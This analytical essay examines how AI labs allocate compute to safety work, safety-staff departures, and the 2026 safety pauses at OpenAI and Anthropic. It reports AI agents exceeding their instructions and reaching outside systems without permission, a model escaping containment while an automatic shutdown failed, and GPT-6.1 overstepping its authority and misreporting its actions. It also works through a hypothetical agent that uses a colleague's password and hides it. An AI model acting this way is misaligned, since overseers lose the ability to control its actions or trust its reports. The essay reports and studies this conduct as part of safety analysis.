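Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Final training runs of the models it released took about $0.5 billion, or 7%. Serving customers took $1.8 billion, or 26%, and the remaining two thirds went to experiments and other research. These figures are rough, because they rely on projections that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and on a guess that it spread some research costs over two years. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development.

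On these numbers, a lab could free enough compute for a second attempt at its biggest model by postponing about a ninth of a year's experiments, without taking any from safety research. But a training run needs all its chips at the same time. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 chips at the end of 2023 and 390,000 a year later, so perhaps 200,000 in the middle of 2024. GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips may therefore have occupied between a fifth and half of the company's computing power for several months. Experiments are also hard to postpone. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute for experiments was one reason that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model.

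Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a month and uses 60 for research and training, 35 for customers and 5 for safety. (Safety then gets 7.7% of the compute that doesn't go to customers, slightly more than at Anthropic.) A training run disappoints, and the lab decides to repeat it, which takes 15 units. How much compute safety work loses depends on which uses the lab takes those units from.

| Who gives up the 15 units | Other research and training | Customers | Safety |
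|---|---|---|---|
| Research and safety, in proportion | 46.2 | 35 | 3.8 |
| Safety first, then research | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Research only, with safety protected | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| Everyone, in proportion | 51 | 29.8 | 4.2 |

If managers cut research and safety in proportion, safety loses about 1.2 of its 5 units, or 23%. If they cut safety first, it loses all 5 units, and research loses another 10. If they protect safety completely, the other researchers lose only 1.2 units more than under the proportional cut, which is 2% of their original 60. A lab therefore gains very little for the rerun by taking chips from its safety team, because the team had so few.

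The way OpenAI allocated compute suggests how safety work could lose compute without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose safety work gets 3 of its 5 units of compute from the quarterly budget and the other 2 from flex requests. If the lab starts its rerun mid-quarter and stops granting flex requests to all teams, safety work loses 40% of its compute, although its official budget hasn't changed.

Growth in compute can hide a cut to safety work or make one unnecessary. A lab that has 100 units of compute and quadruples that in a year grows by about 12% a month, so it has 15 new units after about five weeks. If all of them go to the rerun, safety keeps its 5 units while its share of the total falls from 5% to 4.3%. The safety team loses only the new chips it might otherwise have received. In practice, though, managers have usually promised new chips long before they arrive.

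No lab that had a disappointing run has published how much compute its safety work received before and after it, so we can't tell which row of the table best matches what the labs did. Safety research was not on the reported list of projects that OpenAI postponed during its code red. OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August 2026, but in response to a security failure, not a weak model.

### The end of Superalignment

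After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI told the other members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them new jobs within the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's wider research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. A reasonable argument for this approach is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can find problems while there is still time to fix them. Holmes takes this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* but writes that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would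 give safety enough priority.

A separate safety team also makes cuts visible. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, outsiders could see that 25 people had changed jobs. If a manager now asks five safety researchers in a mixed group to spend the next quarter repairing a training run, the group keeps its name and headcount, so reporters would probably never hear about it.

More safety researchers had left by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Altman later told the New Yorker that such departures happened because his "vibes" didn't suit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The difference in outlook he described had existed for years, and former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic for similar reasons long before any of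 the disappointing runs.

People leaving OpenAI in early 2024 also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that their separation agreements let the company take back vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, if managers had been moving safety staff to failing projects at that time, some of the people who knew could have lost a lot of money by saying so.

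### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the current models to be low-risk. The two seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether to keep working at a company that builds these systems.

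By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also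 wrote that OpenAI's messages about the firings might discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. A company can enforce a legitimate confidentiality rule in a way that frightens people who deal with evaluators. If that happened here, it would harm safety more than losing three people, because evaluators such as METR depend on staff being willing to tell them what is wrong.

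No source links the closure of Superalignment, the resignations or the dismissals to a disappointing training run. Those who left complained about priorities, culture and the danger of the technology itself. These complaints would apply at least as well to a lab whose runs were going well. OpenAI says the dismissals concerned confidential information. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs altogether. If many of them do, safety teams will shrink however the next models turn out.

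Publicized departures are also a poor measure of how many people work on safety. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers and 15% of its staff leave in a normal year. The chance that at least ten of the 50 will leave in a given year is then about 21%, even if nothing is wrong. Ten public resignations would look like an exodus, but the lab might have hired 20 people in the meantime. To detect a real shift, outsiders would need quarterly counts of safety staff, including how many were on loan to other projects.

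The closest thing to a link between a disappointing run and safety staffing is at Meta, where the evidence is against a move away from safety work. The lab Meta set up after Llama 4 has its own safety team, and Meta had the money to hire new people for the repair, so it had less need to take them from safety work.

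## Models held back for safety in 2026

Most of the setbacks described so far began with a weak model or a strong rival. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work because they thought their models, or the systems meant to contain them, were not safe enough. These decisions are a useful comparison because a safety shortfall can also make a lab miss a launch date and lose months of work. If labs cut corners whenever an expensive project goes wrong, these cases should show some sign of it.

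### August to November

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions during tests or training and reached outside systems without permission.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

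Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it extended its monitoring and attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, pending more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait for more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

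Anthropic said on August 14 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Around September 1 it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause had probably begun before the August statement, but the two may still be compatible because the pause covered only some training environments.

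In April, before those incidents, Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Some pretraining researchers worked on safeguards while product teams stopped developing new features (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). This is the opposite of a lab moving safety staff to work on a struggling product.

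OpenAI stopped again after an incident on September 20, this time suspending training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also decided not to continue training the research model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

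| When | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 7 | OpenAI | Development of Astra | Released in September as GPT-6 Astra |
| By August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| By August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| After late July | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
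| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### Two failures in GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

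Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

Fazl Barez of Oxford University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly defined either term. He took the first to mean that being given a goal does not entitle a model to do whatever might help achieve it. Suppose a company asks an agent to update its customer records, and the agent finds one file locked. An agent that stays within its authority would stop and ask, while one that doesn't might find a colleague's password and open the file. If that agent were honest, it would then say in its report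 that it had used the password.

The first failure is closely related to the improvement OpenAI wanted. Jain described a model that went beyond what it was asked to do and did not check back for directions. An agent that keeps going when blocked is more useful on a long job, but also more likely to get around a limit that somebody set on purpose.

Suppose that an older model attempts 100 long tasks and runs into a limit of this kind in 30 of them. It stops and asks 25 times and gets around the limit five times, so it finishes 75 tasks without help. A newer, more persistent model stops only ten times and gets around the limit 20 times, so it finishes 90. The newer model scores 15 points higher on a benchmark that counts finished tasks, entirely because it more often did things it had no permission to do.

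The second failure makes the first harder to notice. If the older model leaves one in ten of its unauthorised actions out of its reports, it hides 0.5 of them per 100 tasks. If the newer one leaves out four in ten, it hides eight. Four times as many violations and four times the rate of concealment produce 16 times as many hidden violations. (These figures are invented. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the published information does not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.)

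OpenAI's wording suggests that the model narrowly fell short, although it may have been a polite way to describe a bad result. In the experiments on goals, people were most likely to misreport a result when they had almost reached the target. A company with an October launch planned could have decided that a few of the test questions were unfair, or released the model with a warning. OpenAI did neither, so its decision is better evidence of restraint than cancelling a model that fell far short would be.

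### The successor

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between five and nine weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. That is too short to train a complete new model of this size, but it could be long enough to repeat the post-training. According to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report in Davis (2026), *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, OpenAI had planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and reuse GPT-6.1's base model (the pretrained version) for further research. GPT-6.2 may therefore be a repaired version of GPT-6.1, though this is a guess based on the dates and OpenAI's stated plan.

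If so, OpenAI's decision was closer to a delay than a cancellation. The Associated Press called it a delay from the start, in the headline *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, the lowest in Gray Swan's tracker, is the best public sign that the repair worked. But the tracker has no figure for GPT-6.1, so it can't show an improvement. It also measures a somewhat different problem, since an agent can complete a task without cheating and still misdescribe how it did it.

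The most useful comparison would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed. Even a good result would need checking on new tests. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. A lab in a hurry would be tempted to train this way because it can raise the scores within weeks.

Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the danger a model poses during development. The incidents behind the summer's pauses happened during tests and training, when the public had no access to the models. Jain said that OpenAI wanted safety during internal development as well as after release. If staff continued to experiment with GPT-6.1's base model, they still needed the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI had been building since August.

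### Anthropic's six-week delay

Unlike the others, Anthropic's decision in November came before training began. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On November 30 he published a sequel, which proposed legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

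Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted time to improve its models' alignment and to better protect their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Amodei said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

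He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This condition is sensible because a fixed six-week delay might be too short. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and outsiders cannot check a standard like "satisfied".

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese labs is rarely more than six to 12 months. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks of progress in 2025.

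Delaying pretraining by six weeks doesn't delay all progress by six weeks. Researchers can keep looking for better methods, which the delayed run may then use, and the company can use the chips for post-training or experiments. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

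Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. It called this an experiment. Lifland estimates that this shorter wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The difference arises because the wait applies to every new model and slows how quickly each one can help build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

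These are forecasts from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but the reasoning behind them is sound. How a lab uses its staff and chips during a pause determines how much the lab loses and how much risk the pause removes.

### Safeguards, pressure or publicity

The most favourable explanation for these decisions is that the safeguards worked. The slowdown on Astra is the best evidence for this. OpenAI had written the rule before it had the model, and followed it when its tests suggested that Astra might have crossed the threshold. Soon afterwards, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. The GPT-6.1 decision also followed from internal tests.

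The September pause supports this explanation less well. OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Detection had improved since July, but the August changes were not enough to stop a run quickly.

Both companies were also under pressure, much of it from their own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Senior leaders signed it too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some people in the industry thought the summer's pauses were a direct result of the letter.

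Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine and that even more researchers would have left without a pause. So a pause can serve a company's interests and still make its models safer. Amodei describes a similar effect on hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

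The companies faced government pressure from a Senate investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and a voluntary federal review of new models. In November, Amodei openly presented Anthropic's actions as demonstrating the principles he wanted in legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to change and that calls for restrictions were growing. The delay would therefore have had political value for Anthropic even if it brought little technical progress.

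Both companies were also preparing for stock market listings in August, and Nolan writes that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. OpenAI told Axios about the first slowdown before anyone else, which looks like an attempt to manage its publicity.

Some of the timing counts against this explanation. Anthropic kept quiet about its summer pause for weeks, even while OpenAI was getting credit for its own. It announced the pretraining delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion. The announcement couldn't have helped sell those shares, though it might have helped their price. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), and rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay. One day's rise can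 have many causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed about the lost six weeks.

A safety pause could hide a disappointing training run. In 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report on the August slowdown, one sceptic asks whether labs will start using safety to explain away weak results, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a disappointing run. OpenAI had a reason to worry about how it looked. Its revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which reportedly disappointed investors, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion.

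This suspicion doesn't fit GPT-6.1 well. OpenAI admitted that its model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions, which is more embarrassing than admitting a small improvement. If the model had merely been weak, OpenAI could have released it under a lesser name, as it apparently did with GPT-4.5, or said nothing. The August pauses are harder to judge because OpenAI didn't publish results for the runs it stopped. GPT-6 Astra came out the next month, so at least that project had not failed.

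The run hadn't started, so Anthropic can't have been hiding its result. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested instead that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Records of the original start date and of how the chips were used between November and January would be better evidence of whether the pause was real than either argument.

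Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't see. That seems right for both companies. Safety problems probably started the pauses, since most pauses followed a specific incident or test result. Pressure and publicity probably had more influence on how the labs announced the pauses, and perhaps on how long they lasted.

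Critics who welcomed the cancellation still objected to how OpenAI decided on it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Relying on announcements is also a problem because the public hears when a lab withholds a model that failed a test, but a lab has little reason to announce that it released one.

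### The cost of waiting

OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the work affected its products much less. Sam Altman said the August pause would affect later models but not stop new ones from coming out soon. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and two more GPT-6 models followed within weeks.

The cancelled release probably delayed OpenAI by about a month, from the planned launch in October to the arrival of GPT-6.2 in November. At the second quarter's rate, OpenAI's revenue was about $2.2 billion a month. If selling GPT-6.1 would have raised that by 5%, the company lost about $110 million in revenue, less than 1% of its second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion. The true effect on sales could be well above or below 5%, and OpenAI would also have paid something for the repair.

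A lab loses less by holding back a model if it releases new ones often. When a lab launches a new flagship every two months or so, its customers barely notice if it skips one. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, so the company still had a strong new model to sell. A lab that releases one large model a year would lose much more by cancelling it.

Gan's model of the race, with its factor of 1.08 for each month of head start, gives a rough idea of the competitive cost to Anthropic. If three labs are level, one that loses six weeks sees its chance fall from 33% to about 31%. If it really loses only three days, its chance falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. (The two estimates are not independent, since the AI Futures Project also supplied the scenario behind Gan's figures.)

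A lab that delays loses even less ground if a rival delays too. OpenAI paused training twice, for about 25 days in total, though the pauses may have affected different runs. If each day of delay sets both companies back equally, Anthropic's six-week delay would lose it only about 17 days relative to OpenAI. Companies can't safely agree in private to delay together. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

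Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. It was earning more than OpenAI, and in November its Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of Meta's best-known new model on the Intelligence Index. The worked example on rushing predicts that a clear leader will wait. A lab in xAI's position would find it harder to wait the same six weeks.

Some of the delays may have hurt the labs more. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, and any delay to it would have affected later models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models with internet access blocked. The resumed training may include the run that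 was on hold in August.

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1's base model for further work and had a successor on sale by November, whereas Pfizer had no improved version of torcetrapib to sell two months after it stopped the trial. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay of about a month for safety, but weak evidence of what it would do about a flaw that took a year to fix.
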